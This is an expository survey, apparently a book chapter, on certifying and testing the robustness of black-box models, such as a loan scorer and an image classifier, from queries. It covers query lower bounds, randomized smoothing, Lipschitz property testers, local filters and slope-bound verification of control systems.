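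Even with tolerance, some classes can't be certified. If a model may label one point in the plane differently from the rest, and the auditor doesn't know which point, no finite number of queries is enough to certify the model. The problem is the same as with Model A, except that the point could be anywhere in a continuum. This class is about as simple as a class can be by VC dimension, the usual measure in learning theory, so a low VC dimension doesn't guarantee that a model can be certified.

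The paper also points out that a failed attack is a certificate if the attack chooses all its queries in advance and is perfect for a class, meaning that it finds a violation whenever there is one. The queries then form a witness set. For an arbitrary neural network, neither Square Attack nor HopSkipJump is guaranteed to find a violation when there is one.

An auditor can't confirm these assumptions with the queries that rely on them. A model that is monotone except at one unqueried profile would pass the 455-query check, so the auditor needs another reason to assume monotonicity, such as the model's design. For real-valued inputs, auditors usually assume a limit on how fast the output can change, which lets them cover a neighbourhood with finitely many queries.

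### Oracles that return counterexamples

A label query returns the label of one input. A stronger kind of query would check a whole neighbourhood and return either "no violation" or an example of one. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) measure the difference between the two in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*. They study learning an unknown rule rather than auditing a fixed model, but the comparison also applies to auditing.

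The rules in their example are conjunctions, such as "approve if the applicant owns her home and has not missed a payment". The learner is given random labelled profiles and must find a rule that, for almost every profile, agrees with the true rule on that profile and on all others that differ from it in up to ρ answers. Even if the learner can also query labels near the examples, the number of examples and queries needed grows exponentially with ρ. If all profiles are equally likely, 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) label queries still don't guarantee success. This limit is harmless for the loan model, because the theorem covers at most seven changed features out of thirty and 2^6 is only 64. With 3,072 yes/no features and 100 changes, the limit is 2^99 label queries, or about 6 × 10^29.

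The reasoning is similar to the hidden-violation argument. The true rule may have 2ρ conditions, which a random applicant almost never meets, so nearly every answer is "decline". There are 2^(2ρ) such rules on a given set of features, and each "decline" eliminates only one of them.

The learner now has an oracle that compares a proposed rule with the true one throughout a neighbourhood of radius ρ and returns a counterexample if they differ. The learner starts with a rule that requires both "yes" and "no" for every feature, so the rule declines everyone. Each counterexample is an applicant whom the true rule approves, so the learner deletes every condition that this applicant fails. With 30 features, there are only 60 conditions to delete, so the learner makes at most 60 more oracle queries than it draws random examples. About 3,600 examples are enough for 95% confidence that the learned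 rule disagrees with the true one near at most 1% of profiles.

The oracle's radius has to match the radius of the claim. Gourdeau and colleagues show this with two rules, one that approves applicants who answer "yes" to the first ρ questions and one that requires "yes" to the first ρ + 1. Suppose every applicant answers "no" to everything. Within any radius smaller than ρ, both rules decline everyone, so the oracle can't distinguish them. At radius ρ, they disagree about one profile. By the same reasoning, a certificate that covers two changed answers is not evidence that the model is robust to three.

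An auditor with a counterexample oracle for the loan model would need one call per applicant instead of 4,525 queries. But if the auditor has to build the oracle from label queries, the lower bound applies and each call requires querying the whole neighbourhood. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that an attack could serve as an imperfect oracle. Its counterexamples would be genuine, but "no violation" would mean only that the attack had found no counterexample. With access to the weights, software can sometimes prove that there is no violation.

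### Randomized smoothing

Another way around the lower bound is to build a new model that can't misbehave at a single input, whatever the original does. Randomized smoothing does this by taking a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each of the 3,072 values in each copy.
2. Query the original model, called the base model, for the label of every copy.
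3. Return the most common label.

The smoothed model is an idealized version of this procedure that uses infinitely many noisy copies. If the base model mislabels one image and no others, the smoothed model is unaffected, because a noisy copy has zero probability of matching that image exactly.

If a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, gets the label "cat", the smoothed model says "cat" for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

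r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.32.

To derive the formula, suppose the image moves by a distance r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The region of image space that the model labels "cat" has an unknown shape. In the worst case, it is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. The share of "cat" votes then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below σΦ⁻¹(p). *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that also uses the share of the second most common label. It reduces to this one if all the remaining votes could go to a single other label.

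The auditor has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, which limits the radius they can certify. Even if all n copies get the same label, p could be slightly below 1. In that case, at an error level of 0.001, the auditor can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n), the value at which n matching votes have a probability of 0.001.

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
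|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

With 100,000 queries and σ = 0.25, the radius can't exceed 0.95, which is smaller than the change from moving a single colour value from 0 to 1. A larger σ allows a larger radius, but it makes the copies harder to recognise, so the votes are less likely to agree. The error level applies to each image separately, so an auditor who certifies 1,000 images should allow for about one false certificate.

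The certificate covers the smoothed model, not the base model that the auditor queried. The noise typically moves an image by about 55σ, because each image has 3,072 values and √3,072 is about 55. The largest radius in the table is 4.35σ, so practically none of the queries land inside the certified neighbourhood. The base model could mislabel images throughout that neighbourhood and the smoothed model's certificate would still be valid.

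An auditor can construct the smoothed model from queries alone, but customers benefit only if the provider uses it. The provider would then have to answer each request with a vote, and a vote of 1,000 copies takes about 1,000 times as much computation as a single answer. If the provider keeps running the base model, the certificate doesn't apply to the model customers use.

### Objections to treating certificates as security

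Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics but argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main objection is that a certificate guarantees only that the label stays constant, not that it is correct. If an attacker has already altered an image and the model mislabels it, the wrong label can be certified too. They give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a share of 0.75. Every input gets a certified radius of 0.67σ by the formula above, though the classifier is useless.

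Requiring a constant label is sometimes wrong, because a small change to an input can change its correct label. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) shows handwritten threes that a few strokes would turn into eights. A model that kept the label "three" throughout such a neighbourhood would be stable but wrong. Gourdeau therefore distinguishes robustness that requires a constant label from robustness that requires the correct label at every point.

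The objection about correctness applies more to models in use than to audits. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest possible adversarial example if the true label is known. An auditor with a labelled test set knows the true labels and can report the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified. The useless classifier would score badly on this measure. But once the model is in use, nobody knows the true label of a new image, and the certificate is not evidence that the image is unaltered.

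An attacker doesn't have to use the distance in the certificate, and Cullen and colleagues calculate how much protection remains under a different one. In 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ2 radius of 0.95 guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.95/√3072, or about 0.017, which is 4.4 steps of 1/255. A slight rotation of the image can exceed both limits. Cullen and colleagues add that many certified radii are too small to rule out changes that people can't see. Even a large radius is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart ordinary images are.

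Certificates may also help attackers, because a certified radius tells them where not to search for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This conflicts with the purpose of a public audit, though an auditor could publish the share of images certified at each radius and withhold each image's own radius.

Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that a certificate improves security even if the protection is incomplete. They agree, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent and draw attention away from other defences. The objection is stronger for an auditor, whose claim covers only one neighbourhood and who can state the limits next to the result.

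The other reply is that researchers are still writing for technical users and aren't responsible for what everyone else expects. Cullen and colleagues answer that people without technical training will read the claims anyway, and may rely on them in industries where mistakes have serious consequences. Their argument depends on a prediction about how people respond to certificates, which they support by analogy with privacy guarantees. Researchers have studied what users expect from those guarantees, and Cullen and colleagues call for similar studies of certified robustness.

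## Testing smoothness across a finite input space

An auditor who wants to be certain that the lender's claim holds has to query every profile. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, avoids this because the auditor only has to distinguish a model that satisfies the claim from one that is ε-far from satisfying it. A model is ε-far if at least a share ε of its scores would have to change for the claim to hold everywhere.

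A tester must accept a model that has the property and reject a model that is ε-far from having it, each with probability at least 2/3. If a model lacks the property but could be repaired by changing less than an ε fraction of its scores, the tester may give either answer. The 2/3 is a convention, and an auditor can raise it by running the tester several times and taking the majority verdict.

### The edge tester

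Picture the 2^30 applicant profiles as the corners of a thirty-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two profiles that differ in one answer. The edge tester checks random edges:

1. Pick a profile uniformly at random.
2. Flip one of its thirty answers, also at random.
3. Query both profiles, and reject the model if their scores differ by more than 0.1.
4. Otherwise repeat, and accept the model after m pairs without a violation.

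The tester never rejects a model that satisfies the claim, and the auditor can choose all the pairs in advance.

This procedure is almost the same as estimating noise sensitivity, but it uses scores instead of labels. Property testing adds a theorem about the whole function. A lemma by Chakrabarty and Seshadhri implies that if a model with n yes/no features is ε-far from c-Lipschitz, at least a fraction ε/n of its edges are violations. The chance that m random edges include no violations is then at most (1 − ε/n)^m, which falls below 5% when m is about 3n/ε.

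If the loan model is ε-far with ε = 0.01, at least one edge in 3,000 is a violation. The auditor needs to test 8,986 pairs, which takes 17,972 queries, or 18 seconds at a thousand queries a second. An exhaustive check would cover 16.1 billion pairs.

Model B, whose score depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, fails on the first pair. Model A, which gives one profile a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.2, almost always passes. The chance of catching it with 8,986 pairs is about one in 60,000. The tester is still working as intended, because repairing Model A requires changing only one of its 2^30 scores, far less than 1%. For Model A to count as ε-far, ε would have to be 2^−30, and n/ε would then be 32 billion, thirty times the number of profiles.

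A third invented model, Model C, scores homeowners 0.7 and everyone else 0.2. Repairing it requires changing half of all scores, as with Model B, but only flips of the home-ownership answer reveal the problem. One edge in 30 is a violation, and the lemma guarantees at least one in 60, so its factor of n is nearly unavoidable for this tester. The auditor needs to test 89 pairs for a 95% chance of finding a violation in Model C.

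### Why a bad model has many bad edges

The lemma needs a proof because a model could break the claim mainly through pairs of profiles that are several changes apart, which the edge tester never compares directly. If a pair breaks the claim, every shortest path between its two profiles contains at least one violating edge, but many pairs could share the same few edges. The proof shows that only a limited number of pairs can share the same edges.

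First, it links the size of the smallest repair to violating pairs at any distance. A repair has to change at least one score in every such pair, and doing so is enough if the new scores are chosen suitably. The unchanged scores are compatible with each other, so they can stay while the new ones are filled in one at a time. Each new score must differ from every score already in place by at most 0.1 per changed answer. Such a value always exists, because if the ranges allowed by two existing scores didn't overlap, those two scores would already violate the claim.

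Next, we collect violating pairs that share no profiles until no more can be added. Every violating pair then contains at least one collected profile, so changing the model's outputs on all the collected profiles would be enough to repair it. An ε-far model must therefore have at least ε · 2^n collected profiles, which form at least ε · 2^n / 2 pairs. For the loan model with ε = 0.01, that is about 5.4 million pairs.

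The last step is to find at least as many violating edges as collected pairs. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri choose the collection with the largest total excess, where a pair's excess is the amount by which its score difference exceeds the limit. Suppose x and y are a collected pair, four changes apart, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The limit is 0.4, so the excess is 0.2. One of the four differences is home ownership. Let x′ be x with that answer flipped.

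If the edge from x to x′ is not a violation, x′ scores at least 0.8. Since x′ is three changes from y, the pair x′ and y also has an excess of at least 0.2. If x′ were in no other pair, replacing x with x′ would increase the total excess, after an arbitrarily small adjustment to break ties. The total is already as large as possible, so x′ must belong to another collected pair. We then move to the partner of x′, flip home ownership again, and repeat the argument. There are finitely many profiles, so this walk must end, and the same swapping argument shows that it can't end without crossing a violating edge.

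Walks from different pairs either don't meet or are the same walk followed from its two ends. Counting both ends of each pair gives at least one violating edge per collected pair. The cube has n · 2^(n−1) edges, so the violating share is at least

(ε · 2^n / 2) / (n · 2^(n−1)) = ε/n

Earlier researchers proved their bounds by showing how to repair a function with few violating edges and then counting the changes. According to Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, this approach becomes very complex for the Lipschitz property, and the resulting bounds get worse as the number of possible outputs grows. Their own argument doesn't construct a repair, and its bound doesn't depend on the number of possible outputs.

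### Bounds for yes/no features and for grids

Jha and Raskhodnikova introduced Lipschitz testing in 2011. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri report that their tester for yes/no features needed on the order of n²/(δε) queries and required every output to be a multiple of δ. If the lender rounds scores to two decimals and the auditor rescales them so that the limit per change is 1, δ is 0.1. With n = 30 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 900,000 queries before constants, compared with 3,000 for n/ε.

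For n features with k possible values each, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri's bound is O(n log k / ε). It covers grids such as 8-bit images with 3,072 colour values, each with 256 levels. Since log₂ 256 = 8, the bound at ε = 0.01 scales as 3,072 × 8 / 0.01, or about 2.5 million, before constants.

Comparing only adjacent values on a grid can miss large violations. Suppose the score depends on a single colour value, and is 0 for the lower 128 levels and 1 for the upper 128. If the claim allows a change of 0.001 per level, about half of all scores would have to change to satisfy it, yet only one of the 255 adjacent pairs violates it. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri's tester therefore picks pairs that differ in one feature by 1, 2, 4 or another power of two. There are 1,793 such pairs among 256 levels, and 255 of them violate the claim because they lie on opposite sides of the jump.

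*Property Testing on Product Distributions* (Chakrabarty, Dixit and colleagues, 2014) gives another tester with an explicit constant. The tester picks a random input and one random feature, then queries the values that a binary search for that feature's value would visit. If that value is 200, the queries could be at 128, 192, 224, 208 and 200. The tester rejects the model if any two answers violate the limit.

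Binary search works here because the search paths to any two levels split at a point that lies between them or is one of them. Suppose levels 100 and 200 form a violation and their paths split at 128. If the score stayed within the limit from 100 to 128 and from 128 to 200, it would also stay within the limit from 100 to 200. So at least one of those two steps is a violation, and the tester finds it if it picks that step's outer endpoint, 100 or 200.

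This handles one feature at a time. To extend it to all features, Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that if a function is ε-far from Lipschitz, its average distances from Lipschitz along the separate features add up to at least ε/4. The resulting tester needs at most 100 · n · log k / ε queries. For the image classifier, that limit is 246 million queries, which would take nearly three days at a thousand queries a second.

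Neither bound depends on the limit c, but the auditor still has to choose its value. Under ℓ1 distance, small permitted changes add up across the image. To guarantee that moving all 3,072 values by one level changes a class score by at most 0.1, c has to be about 0.00003 per level. The auditor then needs scores precise enough to show differences that small.

No tester can use far fewer queries in the worst case. Jha and Raskhodnikova proved that testing models with yes/no features requires on the order of n queries. Chakrabarty and colleagues proved that grids require on the order of n log k when all inputs have equal weight, even if the tester is adaptive and sometimes rejects a good model. Adaptive queries greatly help a search for adversarial examples, but here they can reduce the number of queries by at most a constant factor. The lower bound doesn't include the factor 1/ε, so the best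 dependence on ε is less certain. It also applies to functions that can output any real number, which leaves open whether scores between 0 and 1 are easier to test.

The same queries can test other claims. Chakrabarty and colleagues allow separate lower and upper limits for each feature, and the choice of queries doesn't depend on those limits. A lender could promise that a change of phone number moves the score by at most 0.01 and a bankruptcy by at most 0.3. This removes the objection that counting changed features treats the two alike. With a lower limit of zero and no upper limit, the tester checks whether the model is monotone. Passing this test doesn't justify the 455-query certificate from the previous section, because that certificate requires the model to be monotone without exception.

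### What acceptance means

If the loan model passes all 8,986 pairs, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that changing fewer than 1% of its scores would make the lender's claim hold everywhere. But 1% of all profiles is 10.7 million, and the tester doesn't identify which profiles' scores would need to change.

They could be the applicants' profiles. Suppose the lender has a million applicants a year, all with different profiles, which together make up only 0.09% of all profiles. Suppose also that each applicant's profile has one neighbour whose score differs from hers by more than 0.1, that these million pairs are all different, and that no other edges are violations. One edge in 16,106 is then a violation, and the tester accepts the model 57% of the time. By the lemma, a repair would change at most 0.19% of scores, so the tester's guarantee allows it to accept the model, even though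 every applicant's score could change by more than 0.1 if she changed a single answer.

The problem is worse for images. There are about 10^7398 possible 8-bit images of this size, and almost all of them look like television static. A classifier could behave erratically around every photograph ever taken and still be extremely close to Lipschitz by this measure. Uniform testing is feasible for the image classifier, but it provides almost no evidence about how the classifier behaves on the images people will send.

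### Product distributions

The natural remedy is to give more weight to profiles that are common among applicants. The distance from Lipschitz then becomes the smallest share of applicants, rather than of all profiles, whose scores would have to change. Chakrabarty and colleagues solve this version of the problem for product distributions, in which each feature has its own probabilities and is independent of the others.

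Their tester for yes/no features draws an applicant from the distribution and picks a random feature. If the applicant has the rarer of the two answers, the tester queries her profile and the version with that answer flipped. Otherwise it makes no query. The total cost is at most

(100/ε) · Σ θᵢ

where θᵢ is the probability of the rarer answer to question i. If all answers are equally likely, every θᵢ is 0.5, and the bound for the loan model at ε = 0.01 is 150,000 queries. If each "yes" occurs for only 5% of applicants, the bound falls to 15,000. (The direct calculation for the edge tester gave 17,972 in the uniform case, so the constant of 100 is generous.) Rare answers are cheaper to test because an error that occurs only with a rare answer affects few people.

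An auditor who doesn't know the probabilities can still use random past applicants, provided the features are independent. The bound is then 100 · n / ε for yes/no features, or 300,000 queries here. Independence is hard to meet in practice, because homeowners, for example, tend to be older and have higher incomes, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours.

### Unknown distributions

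Without independence, the number of queries needed can grow enormously. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) studies testers that can query any input and draw random samples from a distribution, but know nothing else about that distribution. Its bound depends on r, the range of the outputs divided by the limit c. The lender's scores run from 0 to 1 and may change by at most 0.1 per answer, so r is 10.

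They prove that a tester needs either a number of samples exponential in n or at least (n/r)^Ω(r) queries, where Ω(r) means at least some constant times r. This holds even if the tester only has to reject models for which half the applicants' scores would have to change.

The proof uses two versions of a model that are hard to tell apart. Under the lender's limits, all applicants in both versions come from a huge collection of paired profiles, and in each pair one profile scores 0 and the other 1. Each answer changed from one of these profiles moves the score 0.1 closer to 0.5, and all remaining profiles score 0.5. The two profiles in a pair are ten changes apart in the sound version, so the claim just holds, but only nine apart in the flawed version, so every pair violates it.

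An auditor who draws an applicant and tries all of that applicant's neighbours finds nothing wrong in either version. The sample is very unlikely to include both profiles of a pair, because there are exponentially many pairs. To find an applicant's partner, the auditor has to query a profile within four changes of the partner, which could lie in any direction. The number of places to look grows roughly as (n/r)^r. Lange and colleagues also show that adaptive queries don't help, because the auditor could have predicted every answer until a query comes close to a partner.

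The theorem doesn't formally cover either running example because it requires r to be an even number of at least 4 and n to be at least 65,536 times r. With the lender's limit, that means at least 655,360 features. For thirty features, the auditor can query all 1.07 billion profiles and then compute the distance under any known distribution without further queries.

### Testers that can abstain

Checking first whether the applicants really follow a convenient distribution is often as hard as the original problem. Chen, Ferreira Pinto Jr. and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testable Testing* that checking whether samples come from the uniform distribution on n yes/no features takes a number of samples exponential in n.

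They propose distribution-robust testing, which adds a third answer, "abstain". The tester is designed for a class of distributions, such as the uniform distribution or all product distributions, but it has to work on whatever distribution it receives. With high probability, it must meet three conditions:

- If the model has the property, the tester accepts or abstains.
- If the model is ε-far from the property under the actual distribution, the tester rejects or abstains.
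- If the actual distribution belongs to the intended class, the tester doesn't abstain.

Without the last condition, a tester could abstain every time and never be wrong. The tester doesn't have to identify the distribution. It may accept or reject even when its assumption about the distribution is false, as long as the verdict is correct.

Chen and colleagues study models that return only yes or no. The table gives some of their results alongside the earlier bounds they use for comparison, omitting logarithmic factors. Bounds without ε treat it as fixed. A conjunction approves applicants who meet every condition on a list. A decision list is a series of rules, and the first one that applies decides the outcome.

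| Property | Uniform distribution assumed | Distribution-robust, designed for uniform | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, adaptive queries | 1/ε | 1/ε | n^(1/3) |
| Decision list, adaptive queries | 1/ε | 1/ε | At least √n |
| Monotone, non-adaptive queries | √n | Between 2^(n^(1/4)) and 2^(√n), up to constants in the exponent | Exponential in n |

Protecting against a wrong assumption takes almost no extra work for conjunctions and decision lists but a great deal for monotone functions, even though the tester only has to detect when it can't be trusted.

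This work doesn't study the Lipschitz property, and its definition covers yes/no outputs, not scores, so it doesn't yet give an auditor of the loan model a distribution-robust Lipschitz tester. Because monotonicity and the Lipschitz property behave so similarly in the uniform case, the monotonicity result is a reason for caution about assuming that such a tester would need few queries.

### Allowing for small flaws

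The edge tester rejects a model as soon as it finds one violation, so a rejection doesn't mean the model is far from Lipschitz. Suppose 0.1% of profiles have a faulty score, no two of them are neighbours, and each violates the limit with all thirty of its neighbours. Changing those scores would repair the model, but 0.2% of its edges are violations, so the tester with 8,986 pairs rejects it almost every time. A model ten times further from Lipschitz may have violations on only one edge in 3,000, in which case it passes 5% of the time.

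The share of violating edges gives a rough estimate of the distance. If the smallest repair changes a share ε of scores, every violating edge must include a changed profile. Each profile has n edges, so at most a share 2ε of all edges are violations, and by the lemma at least a share ε/n are. An auditor who finds that 0.2% of edges are violations can conclude that the smallest repair changes between 0.1% and 6% of scores, apart from sampling error.

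A tolerant tester has to do better than this sixtyfold range. It must accept models that are close to having the property as well as those that have it exactly. Lange and colleagues give one for the Lipschitz property on yes/no features, and describe it as the first that isn't trivial. For any ε below 1/3 and sufficiently large n, it accepts models within ε of Lipschitz and rejects those that are 2.01ε-far. It needs

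(1/ε²) · n^O(√(n log(n/ε)))

queries. For very large n this is far fewer than 2^n, but it is also far more than the edge tester's n/ε.

The algorithm doesn't help with the loan model. At ε = 0.01, it draws (1500/ε)² = 22.5 billion random profiles, 21 times as many as exist. For each profile whose score isn't an outlier, it also has to work out how a repair would change that score.

### Local Lipschitz filters

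The tolerant tester gets these repaired scores from a local Lipschitz filter, a program that sits between a model and its users. When a user asks for one applicant's score, the filter queries the model on the applicant's profile and on others, then returns a score that may differ from the model's. With high probability, all the scores it could return form a single function that satisfies the claim, regardless of the order of requests. If the model already satisfies the claim, the filter returns the model's scores unchanged.

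Lange and colleagues construct two filters. One aims to change few scores. For the lender, it would handle a request like this:

1. Find every profile that forms a violating pair with the applicant's.
2. Decide whether the applicant belongs to a pair in a fixed collection of violating pairs that share no profiles and leave no room for another. An existing algorithm can do this without computing the whole collection.
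3. If she doesn't, return the model's score.
4. If she does, take the profiles outside the collection, subtract 0.1 from each one's score for every answer that differs from hers, and return the highest result, or 0 if they are all negative.

On Model A, the filter pairs the odd profile with another profile within six changes of it. Both have neighbours outside the collection that score 0.2, so the filter gives both a score of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. This lowers the odd profile's score from 0.9 and its partner's, which was fine, from 0.2. The filter therefore changes two scores when changing one would have been enough. In general, it changes at most twice as many scores as the smallest repair.

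The other filter limits the total size of the changes. Each round pairs profiles with large violations and moves their two scores towards each other, reducing the largest remaining excess by a third. The total change is at most twice the minimum, but the result satisfies a slightly looser limit, such as 0.101 per answer instead of 0.1.

The factor of two explains the tolerant tester's ratio of 2.01. The tester runs the score-changing filter on random profiles and measures how often the filter's output differs from the model's score. If the model is within ε of Lipschitz, the filter changes at most about a 2ε fraction of the scores. If the model is 2.01ε-far from Lipschitz, the filter must change at least a 2.01ε fraction, because its output is Lipschitz. The tester accepts if the measured fraction is below 2.005ε.

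Both filters are practical only if r is small. The filter that changes few scores needs n^O(r) queries per request. With the lender's limit of 0.1 per answer, two profiles that differ in up to nine answers can form a violating pair, so step 1 alone takes about 23 million queries for one applicant, or more than six hours. If the lender allowed 0.5 per answer, only the thirty immediate neighbours could form a violating pair with the applicant's profile.

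The tolerant tester must also handle functions with no fixed range. It can do this because a Lipschitz function of many yes/no features is close to its average on almost all inputs. If changing one feature changes the output by at most 1, all but a fraction ε/n of the outputs lie within √(n log(n/ε)) of the average. The tester queries one random profile, ignores scores far from that profile's score, and runs the filter on the rest. This is why its query count contains a square root.

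A filter protects customers only if the provider returns the filter's answers, as with randomized smoothing. Lange and colleagues intend their filter for a data curator who protects individuals' privacy by adding random noise to a statistic before releasing it. The amount of noise needed depends on how much one person's record can change the statistic. An outside analyst who supplies the function that computes the statistic might understate this change, by mistake or to extract someone's medical record. If the curator first passes the function through a filter, the result stays within the analyst's claimed limit, except with a small, chosen probability, even if the original function does not.

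No filter can work for every model with far fewer queries, at least for large n. An auditor could turn such a filter into a tester for unknown distributions by drawing a few random applicants, requesting their filtered scores, and rejecting the model if any score changed. The lower bound for unknown distributions therefore applies to filters, and Lange and colleagues conclude that some models require (n/r)^Ω(r) queries per request.

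## Continuous inputs

If the image classifier's 3,072 colour values can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, every neighbourhood contains infinitely many images. The exhaustive check that can settle the lender's claim is therefore impossible here, even in principle.

Knowing only that a model is continuous doesn't let an auditor confirm its robustness from a finite number of queries. Suppose an auditor has queried a million images near a photograph of a cat, and the margin (the highest score of any other class minus the score for "cat") was −0.4 every time. Around any unqueried image there is a small ball that contains none of the million. A different model could give the same million answers but have a spike inside that ball, where the margin climbs smoothly from −0.4 at the edge to 0.4 at the centre. Because the ball is small, the spike must be steep. An auditor who knows a limit on steepness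 in advance can rule out such spikes by placing the queries close enough together.

### Covering a neighbourhood

Suppose the margin can't change by more than L per unit of distance, and every image in the neighbourhood is within distance η of a queried image. The margin at any image is then at most Lη higher than at the nearest queried one. If every queried margin is below −Lη, the label is the same throughout the neighbourhood.

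With L = 4 and a margin of −0.4, a single query is enough to certify the label "cat" for every image less than 0.1 away. To certify a radius of 0.2, the auditor has to query other images too. If their margins are also about −0.4, η has to be just under 0.1, or half the radius.

The balls of radius η around the queried points have to cover the ball of radius r. In d dimensions, the larger ball has (r/η)^d times the volume of each smaller one, so the auditor needs at least (r/η)^d queries.

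| Spacing η | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the radius | 2 | 2 | 26 trillion |
| Half the radius | 4 | 1,024 | 10^925 |
| A tenth of the radius | 100 | 10 billion | 10^3072 |

These figures are lower bounds. For example, the bound for covering a disc with discs of half its radius is four, but doing so takes seven. Even the first row is impractical for the image classifier, because 26 trillion queries would take about 800 years at a thousand a second and would extend the certified radius by only 1%.

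If the margin is the same everywhere, choosing the points more cleverly doesn't avoid this, because any gap wider than η leaves room for a cone of height Lη that satisfies the slope bound and touches no queried point. But where the margin is far below zero, the auditor can space the queries more widely.

### Where the slope bound comes from

The covering argument assumes a known limit L on how fast the output changes, but that limit is often the property under audit. An auditor who assumes L = c when testing whether a score changes by at most c per unit of distance is assuming the claim being tested.

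An auditor who assumes some larger L can't prove the claim with any finite number of queries. Between the queried points, the score could still have ripples that are steeper than c but too narrow for any query to hit. If all pairs of queried points respect the limit, what follows for every other pair x and y is

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c · ‖x − y‖ + 2(c + L)η

The last term hardly matters for inputs that are far apart, but for very close inputs it is larger than the change the claim allows. A prior slope bound is therefore more useful for proving that a label is constant than for proving a tighter slope bound.

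Choosing a very large L to be safe greatly increases the number of queries, which grows as L^d. *Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) gives slope bounds for small networks that predict house prices from eight features. For one three-layer network, multiplying the slope bounds of the layers, which requires the weights, gives 134. The steepest observed slope was 5.22. Using 134 instead of 5.22 as L makes the spacing about 26 times finer, which across eight features multiplies the number of queries by nearly 200 billion.

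### Verification that assumes a bound

Control theory often assumes that a Lipschitz bound exists, because it guarantees that a system's equations of motion have a unique solution. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) also assumes that the bound's value is known. Its aim is to prove that a system settles to rest. A query specifies a state x and returns f(x), the direction and speed of the state's change.

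The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which works like energy. If V is positive everywhere except at rest and always falls as the system moves, the system must come to rest. V falls at x if ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0, where ∇V is the gradient of V. The verifier knows V but knows f only at the queried states. If a queried state within distance δ of x returned the answer y, then using y in place of f(x) causes an error of at most MLδ, where M is the steepest slope of V. The proof therefore works if ∇V(x) · y is below −MLδ near every queried state. (The evenly spaced version that Hsieh and colleagues state uses twice this margin.)

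According to Hsieh and colleagues, an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues used nine million evenly spaced samples to prove the stability of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system whose state is just two numbers. Their own method places samples only where the proof needs them:

1. Connect the sampled states into triangles.
2. In each triangle, use a solver to look for a state where none of the three corner samples proves that V falls.
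3. Query the system at any such state. If V doesn't fall there, discard V and try another candidate. If it does, add the state to the samples, draw smaller triangles, and return to step 2.

For the Van der Pol oscillator, this took 488 samples and less than two seconds. A steering controller for a vehicle took 829 samples, and a controller that keeps a unicycle on a path took 9,825. An inverted pendulum took 78,182, and Hsieh and colleagues don't list it as a full success. V falls more and more slowly near the rest point, leaving no margin for error, so the proofs exclude a small ball around that point. The method works in two or three dimensions, but it doesn't avoid the exponential growth for larger systems.

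Zhang, Ruan and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, look for the lowest and highest values that a system controlled by a neural network can reach. For a single input, suppose the auditor has queried the points a and b. With a slope bound L, the output between them can't fall below

[f(a) + f(b)]/2 − L(b − a)/2

The method calculates this limit for every interval, queries the point where the output could be lowest, and stops when the lowest possible value is within a tolerance of the lowest observed value. With several inputs, each step of the search over one input runs a full search over the next. If each search takes ten queries, six inputs take a million queries. The largest test case is an aircraft model with twelve state variables, six of which vary, each only between 0.9 and 1.

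The auditor doesn't have to supply L, because Zhang and colleagues estimate it as the steepest slope observed so far multiplied by a safety factor above 1. They prove that the method's range contains every reachable value, even if the search stops early, but the proof needs L to be a true bound on the slope. The estimate is guaranteed to be a true bound only in the limit of infinitely many queries. Suppose the first two queries, at the ends of the range, both return 0.2. The steepest observed slope is then zero, so the estimate of L is also zero. Taken literally, the method stops and reports that the output is 0.2 everywhere, even if the output drops to −5 halfway between the two queries.

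### Claims that allow exceptions

Without a slope bound, an auditor can still test claims that allow the model to misbehave on a small share of inputs, but the outputs may need to be bounded. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a function is from having a property by the average size of the changes needed to give it that property. If a function has the property, replacing its values in a tiny region with A in one half and −A in the other can move it arbitrarily far from having the property, provided A is large enough. The region can still be too small for any fixed number of queries to find, so the paper assumes a limit on the size of the outputs. Class scores already lie between 0 and 1, so a region with a probability of one in a million can add at most one in a million to the average.

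A classifier's labels jump at the boundary between classes, so a slope bound cannot apply to them. The counterpart for labels is a limit on the boundary's surface area. If the surface area is large, many inputs lie close to a change of label.

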